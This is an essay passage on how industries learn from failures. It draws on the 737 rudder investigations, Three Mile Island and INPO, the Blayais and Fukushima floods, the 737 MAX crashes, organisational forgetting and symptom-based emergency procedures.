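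Boeing proposed instead that a fault in the yaw damper had suddenly cleared, making the nose swing left, and that the captain had responded with light pressure on the right pedal. Its simulation also matched the recorded headings to within one degree. The recorder stored the heading only once a second, and Boeing's simulation included a brief swing to the left between two readings. The Board could not rule out this swing. But Boeing's version required the captain to react within a fraction of a second, and both pilots to be wrong about which pedal he had pushed and how hard.

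The captain's estimate of how far the pedal had moved fell from three or four inches to one or two in a later interview, so the Board was right to give more weight to the direction and force of his push, on which the two pilots agreed. It could not have obtained this evidence from either crash.

In June 1997 investigators sat in a parked 737 with a deliberately jammed valve. When they pushed the left pedal hard, it usually began moving back towards them, and no amount of pressure could stop it. With the valve's slide jammed about a quarter of the way off centre, the rudder recovered as soon as they stopped pushing, but with it jammed halfway, easing off did not always help. Pressing harder, the instinctive response to a reversal, would have prolonged it.

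### A verdict of "most likely"

The Board adopted its report on flight 427 on 24 March 1999, four and a half years after the crash. It concluded that a jammed valve had "most likely" made the rudder move opposite to the pilots' command, and that the same had probably happened on the other two aircraft. It acknowledged that nobody had found a mark left by a jam or explained how the valve could jam in normal flight.

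The report also records the parties' views. USAir and the pilots' union blamed the rudder. Boeing thought it plausible that a startled pilot had pushed the left pedal and held it down. Parker Hannifin said there was no evidence that its valve had failed, and the FAA, which had certified the aircraft, found too little evidence to blame the rudder. Every party favoured an explanation that suited its own interests, which is a good reason to have an independent body decide. But excluding Boeing would have been a mistake, because its engineers worked out how the reversal happened.

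The pilots' union argued that the simulations of all three events needed the rudder to move at the speed a jammed valve would produce, and that three different pilots were very unlikely to have moved their rudders at the same rate. This argument is inconclusive because the simulations had assumed a jammed valve, and other assumptions could also fit the sparse data. The Eastwind crew's testimony and the physical demonstration are stronger evidence. Boeing's suggestion was not absurd, since in November 2001 an Airbus crashed in New York after its first officer responded to a wake with violent and unnecessary use of the rudder.

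The original investigation of the Colorado Springs crash did not determine a cause. In March 2001, ten years after the crash, the NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain, United Airlines Flight 585* (2001) attributed it to a rudder reversal. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Boeing had by then redesigned and refitted the rudder control units on all 737s flown in the United States.

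The Board did not assume the new valve had solved the whole problem. It noted that the 737 still relied on one rudder and one main actuator, and it concluded that the double valve was "not reliably redundant". In February 1999, the rudder of a 737 with the redesigned valve had apparently swung to its limit in flight, and investigators had found no cause.

In an earlier case, in 1984, an airline removed a rudder unit after the rudder went hard over in flight, and tests found nothing wrong with it. The unit went into another aircraft, where the same thing happened, and tests again found nothing. Parker Hannifin first told the Board about this in January 1999. "No fault found" had meant only that the available tests could not detect the fault. In 2002 the FAA ordered a new rudder control system for the 737 and gave airlines six years to install it.

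### Ice that melted before anyone arrived

On 17 January 2008, British Airways flight 38 from Beijing lost power from both engines shortly before landing at Heathrow and came down short of the runway, but nobody died. Too little fuel had reached the engines of the Boeing 777, although there was plenty in the tanks and the fuel met the required standard.

Ice was an obvious possible cause because water in the fuel could have frozen during the long, cold flight. But any ice had melted by the time investigators examined the aircraft, and nobody knew enough about how ice formed and moved in a large jet's fuel pipes. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and Boeing had to run tests on laboratory rigs, which showed that soft ice could build up inside the pipes while fuel flowed slowly, then come loose when the engines drew more. Enough could arrive at once to block the heat exchanger meant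 to warm the fuel.

In November 2008 a Delta Air Lines 777 briefly lost power from one engine over Montana. The crew recovered, and investigators had a second case to compare with the first. They wrote in their final report, in 2010, that the certification rules had not covered this danger because nobody had recognised it. Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger. As with the 737 valve, investigators could not determine the cause from the physical evidence until experiments had shown what a failure would leave behind.

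### A pattern in old insurance files

Some failures are too rare for any one hospital to recognise, and doctors cannot ethically reproduce them in patients. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting malpractice claims that insurers had settled or otherwise closed. Insurers had compiled these files to deal with lawsuits, but the files contained medical records, expert opinions and accounts from those involved, which reviewers could summarise in a standard way.

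Robert Caplan and colleagues described an unexpected pattern in 1988. The first 900 claims included 14 cases in which a healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia, an injection that numbs the lower body. Doctors restarted all 14 hearts, but six patients later died in hospital, and only one of the eight survivors recovered enough to look after themselves.

Reading the cases together suggested two things doctors could change. Many patients had received enough sedation to seem peacefully asleep, and some had turned blue just before their hearts stopped, so their breathing may have been failing unnoticed. Doctors also seemed to underestimate how far a spinal anaesthetic widens the blood vessels, which reduces blood flow back to the heart. Giving adrenaline or a similar drug earlier might have made resuscitation more effective.

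The files, like the reports that pilots send to NASA, could not show how common such events were. They also overrepresented severe injuries, which are more likely to lead to a claim. The first explanation was probably incomplete, since later case reports described hearts slowing or stopping in patients with normal oxygen levels. But the review revealed a danger to healthy patients and gave researchers possible causes to test.

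### Hindsight and human error

Investigators are prone to hindsight bias because they know how the event ended. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in experiments published in 1975. He asked people to read about an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and judge how likely various outcomes had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not, and were largely unaware that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

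Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested a related bias in 1991. They gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases and changed only whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. When the injury was described as permanent, the share of reviewers who judged the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on expert reviews, including reviews of closed claims. An organisation can reduce the bias by asking some reviewers to judge the decisions before they learn the result, although this is hardly possible after a famous accident.

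Once investigators know the outcome, they can nearly always find someone who might have prevented it, which makes it easy to stop at human error. If the Board had accepted that the pilot of flight 427 pushed the wrong pedal, airlines could have retrained their pilots and left the valve in service. Even when someone did make a mistake, investigators need to know why it seemed sensible and why nothing else prevented the harm.

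### Hospitals and the single root cause

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industry. A small team reconstructs an incident and keeps asking why each step happened until it reaches causes the hospital can fix. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues argue that the name is misleading because it encourages people to look for one cause, when most incidents have several that interact.

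They also criticise how hospitals use the method. Investigators often have limited training and little time, and they may work for the organisation whose decisions they should question. Managers can influence the report. Hospitals often respond with weak actions, such as reminding staff to follow a rule, and do not always check whether these worked. Hospitals also tend to examine their incidents separately, so they may miss problems that affect many hospitals or that only a manufacturer could solve. Peerally and colleagues want hospitals to keep investigating, but with more professional investigators, stronger remedies and more learning across organisations.

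England had already begun to set up a national body modelled partly on aviation. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch started work in April 2017 and became the legally independent Health Services Safety Investigations Body in October 2023. It looks for problems across the health service without assigning blame, and the law restricts disclosure of what people tell it. Its future as a separate organisation is uncertain, because a government-commissioned review by Penny Dash recommended in July 2025 making it part of the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, and the government supported the move.

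Dash's review found that too many safety bodies were producing too many overlapping recommendations, which is a fair complaint. But the merger would put the investigator inside the regulator, which American aviation has avoided. The law could still protect confidential evidence after a merger, though it would be harder to assure staff that the investigator would freely criticise its parent organisation.

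The other reform, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, changes what hospitals do themselves. The National Health Service (NHS) published it in August 2022, replacing rules that had required a formal investigation of every serious incident. Hospitals now plan which kinds of incident to study in depth, based on how much they expect to learn, and may use other methods for the rest. The framework encourages them to look at the whole system of work and to involve patients and families. NHS contracts made it standard for hospitals.

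Hospitals that investigate fewer incidents could investigate them better, but they have to judge what an incident might teach before anyone has investigated it. A plan based on the most common incidents could easily leave out a strange one. The framework allows hospitals to investigate unexpected events outside their plan, but this depends largely on somebody recognising that an event is strange.

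### Asking why the safeguards allowed it

Nancy Leveson developed a method called Causal Analysis based on System Theory, which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. Investigators identify everyone who was supposed to help keep it within those limits, from the operators to the manufacturer and the regulator. They then work out what each was responsible for, what information they had, and why their decisions made sense to them at the time.

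A causal chain for flight 427 might run from a jammed slide to a reversed rudder to a crash, which suggests a better valve as the fix. An investigator using Leveson's method would also ask why the 1984 failures took 15 years to reach the Board, and why the FAA approved the design in the 1960s when its own certification staff worried about the single rudder and actuator. According to USAir, Boeing had also not told airlines that below a certain speed a 737's wing controls could not counter a full rudder deflection. Asking why Boeing had not told them might have led to changes in training and operating speeds while the mechanism was still unknown.

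The Board examined many of the same issues without using Leveson's method, so skilled investigators do not necessarily need it. Mapping a whole system also takes time, and investigators still have to decide where its boundary lies. The method's main advantage over a simple chain of events is that it requires them to examine organisations that were nowhere near the accident. For flight 427, those included a valve maker that had twice tested a faulty unit and found nothing wrong.

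## Carrying one organisation's lesson to the rest of an industry

The American company Babcock & Wilcox supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. By February 1978 one of its managers had explained in writing how operators could ruin a reactor's core by responding wrongly to a stuck valve. The crew at Three Mile Island made this mistake thirteen months later because Babcock & Wilcox had not shared the explanation outside the company.

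### A warning that stayed inside one company

When the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in September 1977, the cooling system lost water through it, the pressure fell, and emergency pumps automatically began adding water. As the pressure dropped, some of the water left in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the system at the right pressure. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in this tank. Because the level was rising, they thought the system was overfilling and cut back the pumps, as they had been trained to do.

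The crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes and shut a second valve behind it. The reactor was nearly new and running at about 9% of full power, so its fuel gave off little heat and was undamaged. Three Mile Island was at 97% when the same sequence began on 28 March 1979. Its crew left the valve open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, traced the warning through Babcock & Wilcox. Joseph Kelly, an engineer who had looked into the Davis-Besse event, wrote to colleagues in November 1977 suggesting clearer guidance for customers on when to stop the emergency pumps. The only reply came from Frank Walters, who worked in the department that dealt with customers and thought the operators had responded correctly, given their training. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency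 cooling, wrote more forcefully to James Taylor, the licensing manager. He said that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core, and he proposed new instructions.

The customer department hesitated over the instructions because it was concerned that, if operators left the pumps running, the pressuriser might fill completely and water would surge through valves and pipes meant for steam. In August 1978 Donald Hallman, a manager in that department, put this concern in writing to Bruce Karrasch, whose group handled questions that involved several departments. Karrasch thought it was a routine matter and never sent a written answer. The instructions were still on hold when the accident happened almost eight months later.

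Nobody at the company had rejected Dunn's warning, but it stalled over a sensible technical question that no one had a deadline to answer. The people waiting had no reason to think the delay was dangerous.

In July 1979 John Ahearne, a commissioner at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), asked the staff how much of the accident they could have prevented if they had seen the manufacturer's analysis. Denton (1980), in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, replied that a year's notice would probably have been enough to avoid most of the consequences. But his office would have given the warning high priority only if the manufacturer or an electricity company had formally reported it. Otherwise, it would have gone into a much slower queue. In an earlier draft, the staff had stated plainly that this queue would have been too slow to prevent the accident.

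Denton called his answer "highly subjective", and he was judging his own agency, but one case supports him. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently worked out that the pressuriser level could mislead operators, and sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in 1978. His analysis did not change any plant's instructions before the accident either.

Derivan, the Davis-Besse shift supervisor, learned what had happened at Three Mile Island from a television report that weekend. He recognised the stuck valve from the diagrams and could not believe that the staff there had never heard about the one at his plant.

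### What the nuclear industry built

After the accident, the NRC required every electricity company with a reactor to make sure that important lessons from other plants reached its operators and its training courses. This was more work than a single company could easily do. According to the NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program (Generic Letter No. 82-04)* (1982), American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year. Reading 3,000 reports at two hours each would take three people working full time, and every company would be reading the same reports.

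The companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, partly in response to the Kemeny commission. Its staff took over the screening of events from American and foreign plants, analysed the significant ones and sent the results to all the companies. The nuclear industry calls this material operating experience. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorsed the arrangement in 1982, but each company still had to decide what a lesson meant for its own plant and act on it. The NRC also warned that the system could reach its full potential only if every company both supplied reports and responded to them.

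INPO ranked the events it found. It simply filed most of them and issued short reports on some for information. A small number led to a "significant operating experience report", with recommendations that every plant had to answer, and INPO's inspectors checked the answers on their visits. INPO has since merged these into one series of event reports graded by importance. Under this system, someone outside the company that was slow to answer Dunn's question about the pressuriser would have been responsible for following it up, and the result would not have been lost among 3,000 reports a year.

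Some of INPO's inspectors come from rival companies. In its chapter of the NRC's *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022), INPO estimated that the industry would lend it 650 people for short assignments that year. About a third of its technical staff were on longer loans, usually 18 to 24 months. Visiting operators are hard to fool because they do the same job, and they go home knowing how another plant handles a problem. INPO's teams compare a plant's practices with those of the best plants, whereas the NRC inspects for compliance with federal rules.

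INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, and chief executives know how their plants compare. It cannot fine or close a plant, but if a company does not respond, INPO's head can approach its chief executive and then its board. The grades also affect what a plant pays for insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer receives copies of the evaluations. As a last resort, INPO can suspend a member, which would make insurance difficult to get, but it has never done so.

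It can be hard to tell whether an unused penalty is an effective threat. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a harsh assessment of the company's senior managers, which reached the company's board, and the chief executive and the president soon left. INPO's pressure worked only after the regulator had used a power that INPO lacks. During its visits to Davis-Besse before 2002, INPO also failed to find the corrosion that was eating into the reactor head.

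### Why rivals share, and what secrecy costs

Nuclear companies cooperate mainly because they are, in the title of Rees's book, "hostages of each other". After an accident at one plant, the public and politicians tend to judge the whole industry. Within months of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Germany had permanently shut eight of its own reactors. American law also makes every reactor owner contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance.

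Suppose that an accident at any plant would cost each company in the industry *S*, and that a report reduces the yearly chance of an accident by *d* at each of *n* other plants. Telling them is then worth about

*n* × *d* × *S*

a year to the company that shares, even if it cares nothing for the others. With 90 plants, a reduction of one in 100,000 at each, and a loss of $10 billion, this comes to $9 million a year, far more than it costs to write a report.

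If *S* is small, as when a rival's customers would switch to a company after the rival had an accident, the company has little reason to warn the rival. American electricity companies were mostly local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost no competitive advantage by helping each other. Some of them now compete, but INPO maintains that they share as readily as before. Its rules bar members from using its information for commercial advantage.

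INPO's evaluations are confidential because plant staff would be less candid if their remarks could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. When the campaign group Critical Mass sued for copies of reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, INPO said it would stop sharing them if they were published. In 1992 an appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold the reports.

Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a good grade is deserved or INPO has been too lenient with its members. It also prevents other industries from learning useful lessons. INPO's chapter of the NRC report describes two limits on this confidentiality. The NRC may observe some evaluations if the plant agrees, and if INPO learns that a company has not reported a breach of federal rules, it makes sure the NRC finds out.

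The nuclear industry's best compromise is probably to separate facts from judgements. Plants must report significant events, such as a stuck valve, to the NRC, which publishes the reports. INPO keeps its opinions of the plants private, including what visiting teams thought of the managers.

### "It couldn't happen here"

People can hear of a lesson from another organisation and change nothing because they decide that it does not apply to them. Richard Cook and David Woods named this habit "distancing through differencing" in a study of a chemical fire at a large factory making high-technology products. The fire broke out during maintenance on a machine, and automatic safety systems put it out. Staff already knew about a similar fire overseas, but they took it seriously only after their own.

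Cook and Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, argue that people reading about an accident at another organisation look for ways it differs from their own. They may think the workers there were less skilled, the equipment older or the managers more careless. Some of these differences are real and some imagined, but either kind lets readers conclude that they have nothing to change.

A plant with a different type of reactor can safely ignore many reports, and one that acted on all of them would have no time for its own problems. But not every difference between plants is a good reason to ignore a report. Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island had different owners, and the reactor at Davis-Besse was nearly idle while the one at Three Mile Island was close to full power. Neither difference affected how the pressuriser misled the crews, and the higher power made the danger at Three Mile Island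 greater.

An organisation that receives an accident report can require anyone who dismisses it to name the difference between the two organisations that would have prevented the accident, and to give evidence for it. Someone who says "our operators are better trained" would then have to show it, perhaps by putting a crew through the same event in a simulator. If the Three Mile Island crews had been tested this way on the Davis-Besse event, they would probably have turned off the pumps, because they had learned the same rule about the pressuriser.

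The wording of a lesson also affects how easily people can dismiss it. In *Learning from failures in complex systems*, Denyer and Pilbeam asked 30 British safety experts how to prevent failures, and distinguished between rules, which tell people exactly what to do, and principles, which leave room for judgement. The experts found rules easier to put into practice. However, a rule written for one plant may not fit any other, while a principle can apply widely but leave people unsure what to do. An industry therefore has to share both. A flood in France shows what can happen when one of them is lost.

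### A flood in France and a flood in Japan

On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water up the Gironde estuary in south-west France at high tide. Waves came over the dykes at the Blayais nuclear plant, and water ran through underground passages into rooms that held safety equipment. The storm had also cut some of the plant's power lines, so emergency diesel generators had to supply two of the four reactors for a time. The two worst-flooded reactors lost pumps meant to cool the core and the containment building in an accident. Flooded approach roads delayed help, but the reactors stayed under control. The plant's owner, EDF, had concluded before the storm that the dykes were too low but had postponed raising them.

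The flood at Blayais showed that the plant needed higher dykes. More broadly, it showed that a single flood can disable several safety systems at several reactors at once, including backups that engineers had assumed would fail independently. Suppose each of two pumps has a one-in-100 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. But if any flood that reaches one pump also reaches the other, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of such a flood.

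France reassessed the flood risk at all its nuclear plants and strengthened many of them. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), James Acton and Mark Hibbs report that several other European countries also improved their flood defences, and argue that Japan's plant owners and regulator should have done the same.

Fukushima Daiichi was on a different ocean, and the hazard there was tsunamis caused by earthquakes rather than flooding caused by storms. The cause matters when engineers estimate how high the water might reach, but it makes little difference once the water is inside a building. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the plant, where the ground at four of the six reactors was only 10 metres above sea level. It flooded diesel generators and electrical switchboards, many of them in basements, and three cores melted. One air-cooled generator in a higher position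 kept working and supplied the other two reactors, whose fuel survived.

In 2006, after other floods abroad, Japan's regulator and electricity companies set up a group to study the danger, so a failure of news to reach Japan does not fully explain the disaster. The Japanese parliament's investigation found that TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, had told the group that a 14-metre wave could cut off all power to one of its reactors. Two years later TEPCO itself calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres. Its managers doubted the estimate and asked a panel of engineers to study it further.

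Hindsight may make this delay look worse than it seemed at the time, because the estimate relied on disputed assumptions about where an earthquake could occur. But TEPCO could have sealed the switchboard rooms or moved one generator uphill without settling that dispute. Either measure would have helped in a flood from any cause, and the flood at Blayais had already shown why such protection was worthwhile.

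Some American plants had not checked their defences either. After Fukushima, the NRC asked every plant to recalculate its risks from floods and earthquakes using current methods, and it reports that all have done so. It does not require plants to repeat the recalculation at fixed intervals, but under a procedure adopted in 2019 its staff continually review new data on natural hazards. This arrangement depends on someone recognising that the new data matter, whereas a fixed schedule would require reassessment even when no new data seemed important.

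### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

An industry sometimes has to act on a lesson before anyone fully understands it. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so the aircraft's software repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing had added this software, called MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that Boeing gave MCAS more authority during development while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the FAA. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

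On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive giving airlines three days to add instructions to their flight manuals telling pilots to switch off the electric motor that adjusted the tail if the nose kept dropping without a command. The directive did not name MCAS, though Boeing described it to airlines a few days later. Boeing began work on a permanent software fix, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that the company and the FAA had considered it acceptable to take about ten months to complete it.

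In December FAA analysts estimated the risk of leaving the software as it was. They expected about 15 fatal crashes over the life of a fleet that would eventually reach some 4,800 aircraft. This sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding the MAX, but most of those crashes lay decades ahead. If each aircraft flies for 30 years, and about 350 were in service during the ten months of waiting, the expected number of crashes in that period is

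15 × (350 × 10/12) / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 0.03

or a chance of about 3%. Grounding would have cost airlines and passengers a great deal, and the investigators had not finished their work. Lion Air's maintenance had been poor. Another crew had also survived the same fault in the same aircraft the night before the crash, by using the switches that the directive now told every pilot to use. On these figures, a careful regulator could have defended waiting.

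The figures depended on how reliably pilots would respond to the fault. According to Peter DeFazio, who chaired the congressional committee that published the estimate, the analysts assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds. If only 90 in 100 did, ten times as many crews would fail, and the risk over ten months would rise to roughly 30%. Only two crews had faced the fault, and one of them had crashed. A failure rate of one in two would imply more than one crash during the wait.

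Two crews are too few to measure anything, and neither had seen the directive. The surviving crew also had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. But there was no better evidence for the figure of 99 in 100, and the FAA could have gathered some quickly by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with the fault and all its alarms. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's pre-certification tests of its assumptions about pilots had not reproduced all the warnings a failed sensor would set off. The strongest argument for grounding the aircraft in November was that nobody knew whether the interim remedy worked, and a mistake could kill everyone on board.

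Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its crew had used the switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel that adjusts the tail against the force of the air. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the MAX the next day, before anyone could show that the two crashes had the same cause, and many other countries followed. The FAA waited for evidence linking the flights and grounded the aircraft on 13 March.

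The FAA also had options between a manual revision and a full grounding. It could have required simulator training, told pilots plainly what MCAS did, or set a short deadline after which unrepaired aircraft could not fly. Any of these would have given airlines outside Indonesia less reason to regard the crash as Lion Air's problem.

### How organisations forget

A lesson does not last by itself, even in an organisation that has accepted it. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who spent much of his career investigating accidents, thought that most of them happen because people fail to use knowledge that already exists. *Learning lessons from chemical incidents* repeats his explanation that organisations have no memory. Only the people in them remember what happened, and those people eventually leave. If 10% of the staff leave each year, whatever their length of service, the share who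 were there at the time of an accident is 0.9^*n* after *n* years, or about 35% after ten years and 12% after twenty.

Kletz described how a safety measure is lost when people forget the reason for it. A company has an accident and introduces a tedious precaution. Some years later, a new manager who wants to save time or money asks what it is for. Nobody can say, so the manager drops it, and eventually the accident happens again. The manager's decision isn't foolish, because organisations do accumulate pointless rules, and people inside them can't easily tell a rule that works perfectly from one that does nothing.

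Trevor Kletz recommended writing the reason beside each rule, with a short account of the accident that led to it, and removing nothing until someone has found out why it is there. Knowing the reason also lets people check whether the danger still exists, and so whether they can safely drop the rule. The US Navy retells the loss of the submarine Thresher every year to remind people why its submarine safety programme exists.

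Sometimes people remember the lesson but never finish applying it. Denyer and Pilbeam cite BP, which had a fatal explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, an oil spill from corroded pipelines in Alaska in 2006, and the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. Inquiries into all three found weaknesses in how the company managed safety. Deepwater Horizon was an offshore rig owned by another company, which may have made Texas City seem remote to the people running the well.

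British child protection has a similar history. After the death of Victoria Climbié in 2000, an inquiry led by Lord Laming made 108 recommendations. In 2007 another child, known as Baby P, died in the same London borough, under the same social services department. Laming complained that some organisations had taken years to adopt recommendations he thought they could have carried out in months. A list of 108 items may be part of the difficulty, because a busy department cannot tell from it which few matter most.

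Attention to safety also fades with time. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), a study of the pharmaceutical industry, Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argue that a serious error makes a company concentrate on safety, which improves its performance. As the error recedes, managers return to other goals, such as developing new products, and the company becomes more likely to make another serious error, which starts the cycle again. On this account, companies forget less because they lose information than because managers spend their time and money on other things.

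Chance could produce some of the same pattern. A company that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even if it learns nothing, and eventually it will have another bad one. The theory is still plausible because it explains why safety can decline at a company whose staff remember the last accident well. Liu and Triantis's *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors* turns the theory into a model in which a company's focus on safety rises after a serious error and then fades.

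If attention fades on its own, an organisation needs a reason other than a new accident to return to an old lesson. INPO's visits can provide one, because inspectors may ask a plant to show that it still follows a recommendation it accepted years ago. INPO also grades the plant, and its chief executive will want a good grade even after losing interest in the original accident.

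## Preparing for failures that cannot be described in advance

Even a perfectly remembered lesson may protect an industry only against a repeat of the same failure. A nuclear plant that has dealt with one faulty valve can still lose cooling water through another valve, a cracked pipe or a maintenance mistake. These failures all have much the same effect on the reactor, so a defence that responds to the loss of water can work against all of them, and against causes nobody has thought of.

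Suppose that the yearly chance of a dangerous upset is *k* from causes on the engineers' list and *u* from causes that are not on it. If the crew can recover from a share *r* of these upsets, the yearly risk of disaster is

risk = (*k* + *u*) × (1 − *r*)

Prevention mostly lowers *k*, whereas better recovery reduces the risk from both known and unknown causes. If *k* is six in 1,000 and *u* is four in 1,000, removing every known cause would still leave a risk of four in 1,000 for a crew with no ability to recover. A crew that could recover from 80% of upsets would reduce the risk to two in 1,000 without removing any cause. This calculation overstates the benefit of recovery because it assumes that people cope as well with an upset they have never seen as with one they have practised.

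### Treating the symptom before the diagnosis

Before the Three Mile Island accident, a reactor crew had to work out what had gone wrong and then find the procedure for that event. Babcock & Wilcox's *Abnormal Transient Operating Guideline (ATOG)* (1981) lists four drawbacks of this approach. A crew that misjudged the event at the start would follow the wrong procedure. Every conceivable event needed its own procedure. If two things went wrong at once, the crew might have to follow two conflicting procedures. Most operators were therefore likely to act on experience and look for the nearest procedure afterwards.

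Writing more procedures would not have solved the problem. Ten possible faults require ten procedures if they occur one at a time, but they can also combine into 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. In *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, Lochbaum (2016) adds that even the right procedure was of little help if the equipment it relied on was broken.

The manufacturer's engineers looked for patterns in past upsets, computer simulations and diagrams of how one failure could lead to others. They found that many different failures disrupted the flow of heat in only a few ways. The water around the core might be too close to boiling, or the steam generators might be removing too little or too much heat from it. Under the new guidelines, operators watched for these three symptoms after any reactor shutdown. They could treat a symptom without knowing its cause, and would probably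 discover the cause while treating it.

Suppose the pumps that feed the steam generators stop, the reactor shuts down, and a relief valve opens and fails to close. Under the old procedures, the crew recognises the loss of feedwater and follows the instructions for it. The leak through the valve has its own procedure, but the crew will use it only if someone realises that there is a leak. The rising water level in the pressuriser suggests that the system is not losing water, so the crew cuts back the emergency pumps.

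Under the new guidelines, the crew checks how far the water is from boiling:

margin = boiling point at the current pressure − temperature of the water

At 150 times atmospheric pressure, water boils at about 342°C, so reactor water at 290°C is about 52 degrees below its boiling point. If a leak halves the pressure, the boiling point drops to about 290°C, and the water can start to boil without getting any hotter.

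Babcock & Wilcox's *Abnormal Transient Operating Guidelines (ATOG)* (1981), a draft for the Oconee plant in South Carolina, sets out what the crew does next. They turn off the main coolant pumps, make sure the emergency pumps are injecting as much water as possible, and close the block valve behind the relief valve. They take these steps whether or not anyone suspects the relief valve. If the leak is somewhere else, closing the block valve will not stop it, but the emergency pumps will still be adding water. The crew reduces the injection only after the margin has returned, regardless of the level in the pressuriser.

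Kelly and Williams (1981), in *Abnormal transient operating procedures for nuclear power plants*, plotted the first 20 minutes of Three Mile Island on the display designed for the new guidelines. The emergency pumps started automatically between two and three minutes after the shutdown. The margin disappeared about a minute later, and an operator stopped the pumps about a minute after that, so the information that should have kept them running was available before the mistake. After 20 minutes, heat was flowing to the steam generators almost normally again, but the margin had not returned.

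The designers already knew about this accident, so it is a weak test of whether their method would handle a new one. They also tried the guidelines in a simulator with several failures at once. Consultants noticed that inexperienced operators used the guidelines while very experienced ones did not. They concluded that the guidelines only described what good operators already did. A more worrying explanation is that experienced people may not open a procedure when they most need it, and experience had misled the crew at Three Mile Island.

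The NRC's staff nevertheless judged the guidelines a significant improvement, partly because they allowed for multiple failures and operator error. NRC's *Task HF4* set the objective that plant procedures generally should let operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that caused it.

Treating symptoms still takes time. Carlyle Michelson, who had warned about the pressuriser before Three Mile Island, compared the guidelines with an April 1981 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One in which a steam generator overfilled. The NRC examined the issue in a wider study of whether operators had enough time to act or plants needed automatic protection.

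The guidelines also assumed that the instruments were correct, apart from expected errors in harsh conditions, and that some safety equipment still worked. Their designers considered the complete loss of most safety systems unrealistic. They argued that a fire or flood would not change the instructions, because operators would respond to its effects using whatever equipment was left. Babcock & Wilcox recognised that studying floods was mainly useful for deciding where to put equipment and how to protect it. At Fukushima, 30 years later, the tsunami disabled the power supply and many of the instruments, leaving the operators with little usable equipment.

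### Portable pumps and their assumptions

After Fukushima, American nuclear plants bought equipment that did not depend on their installed systems, under a programme called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Nuclear Engineering International describes the three phases that the NRC ordered in March 2012. A plant first relies on installed equipment, such as batteries. Workers then connect portable pumps and generators kept on the site. Finally, outside help arrives with enough supplies to keep the reactor and its spent fuel cool indefinitely.

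According to Power Magazine, the industry wanted every plant to be able to respond "no matter what the cause", so it bought pumps, hoses, cables, ventilation fans and satellite communications, and stored food and water for the workers. The pumps are useful after an earthquake, a flood or an event nobody anticipated, if workers can reach and connect them in time. In 2019 the NRC turned its order into a general rule.

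If a plant's batteries last eight hours and workers can connect a generator in five, the plant has three hours to spare. A flood that delays the workers by four hours would exceed that margin. A drill on a dry day measures how long the connection normally takes but reveals very little about how long a flood would delay it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (2014), a group critical of the industry's safety record, objected that the plans covered events only "barely beyond design basis". It wanted plants to store the equipment where one disaster was less likely to destroy it along with everything else, and to monitor its condition in storage. It also wanted pumps that would work whether the pressure in the reactor was high or low. A low-pressure pump cannot force water into a reactor at high pressure, so the crew must first release steam, which requires valves that still work. The group made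 these criticisms before many plants had finished their preparations, but they are still worth raising at any plant, because equipment meant to work "no matter what the cause" may depend on a passable road or a single valve.

### Training people for surprise

Simulators let crews practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create in a real plant or aircraft. However, practice tends to become predictable. Regulators need to test everyone fairly, so they specify a list of manoeuvres, and pilots arrive knowing roughly what will fail and when.

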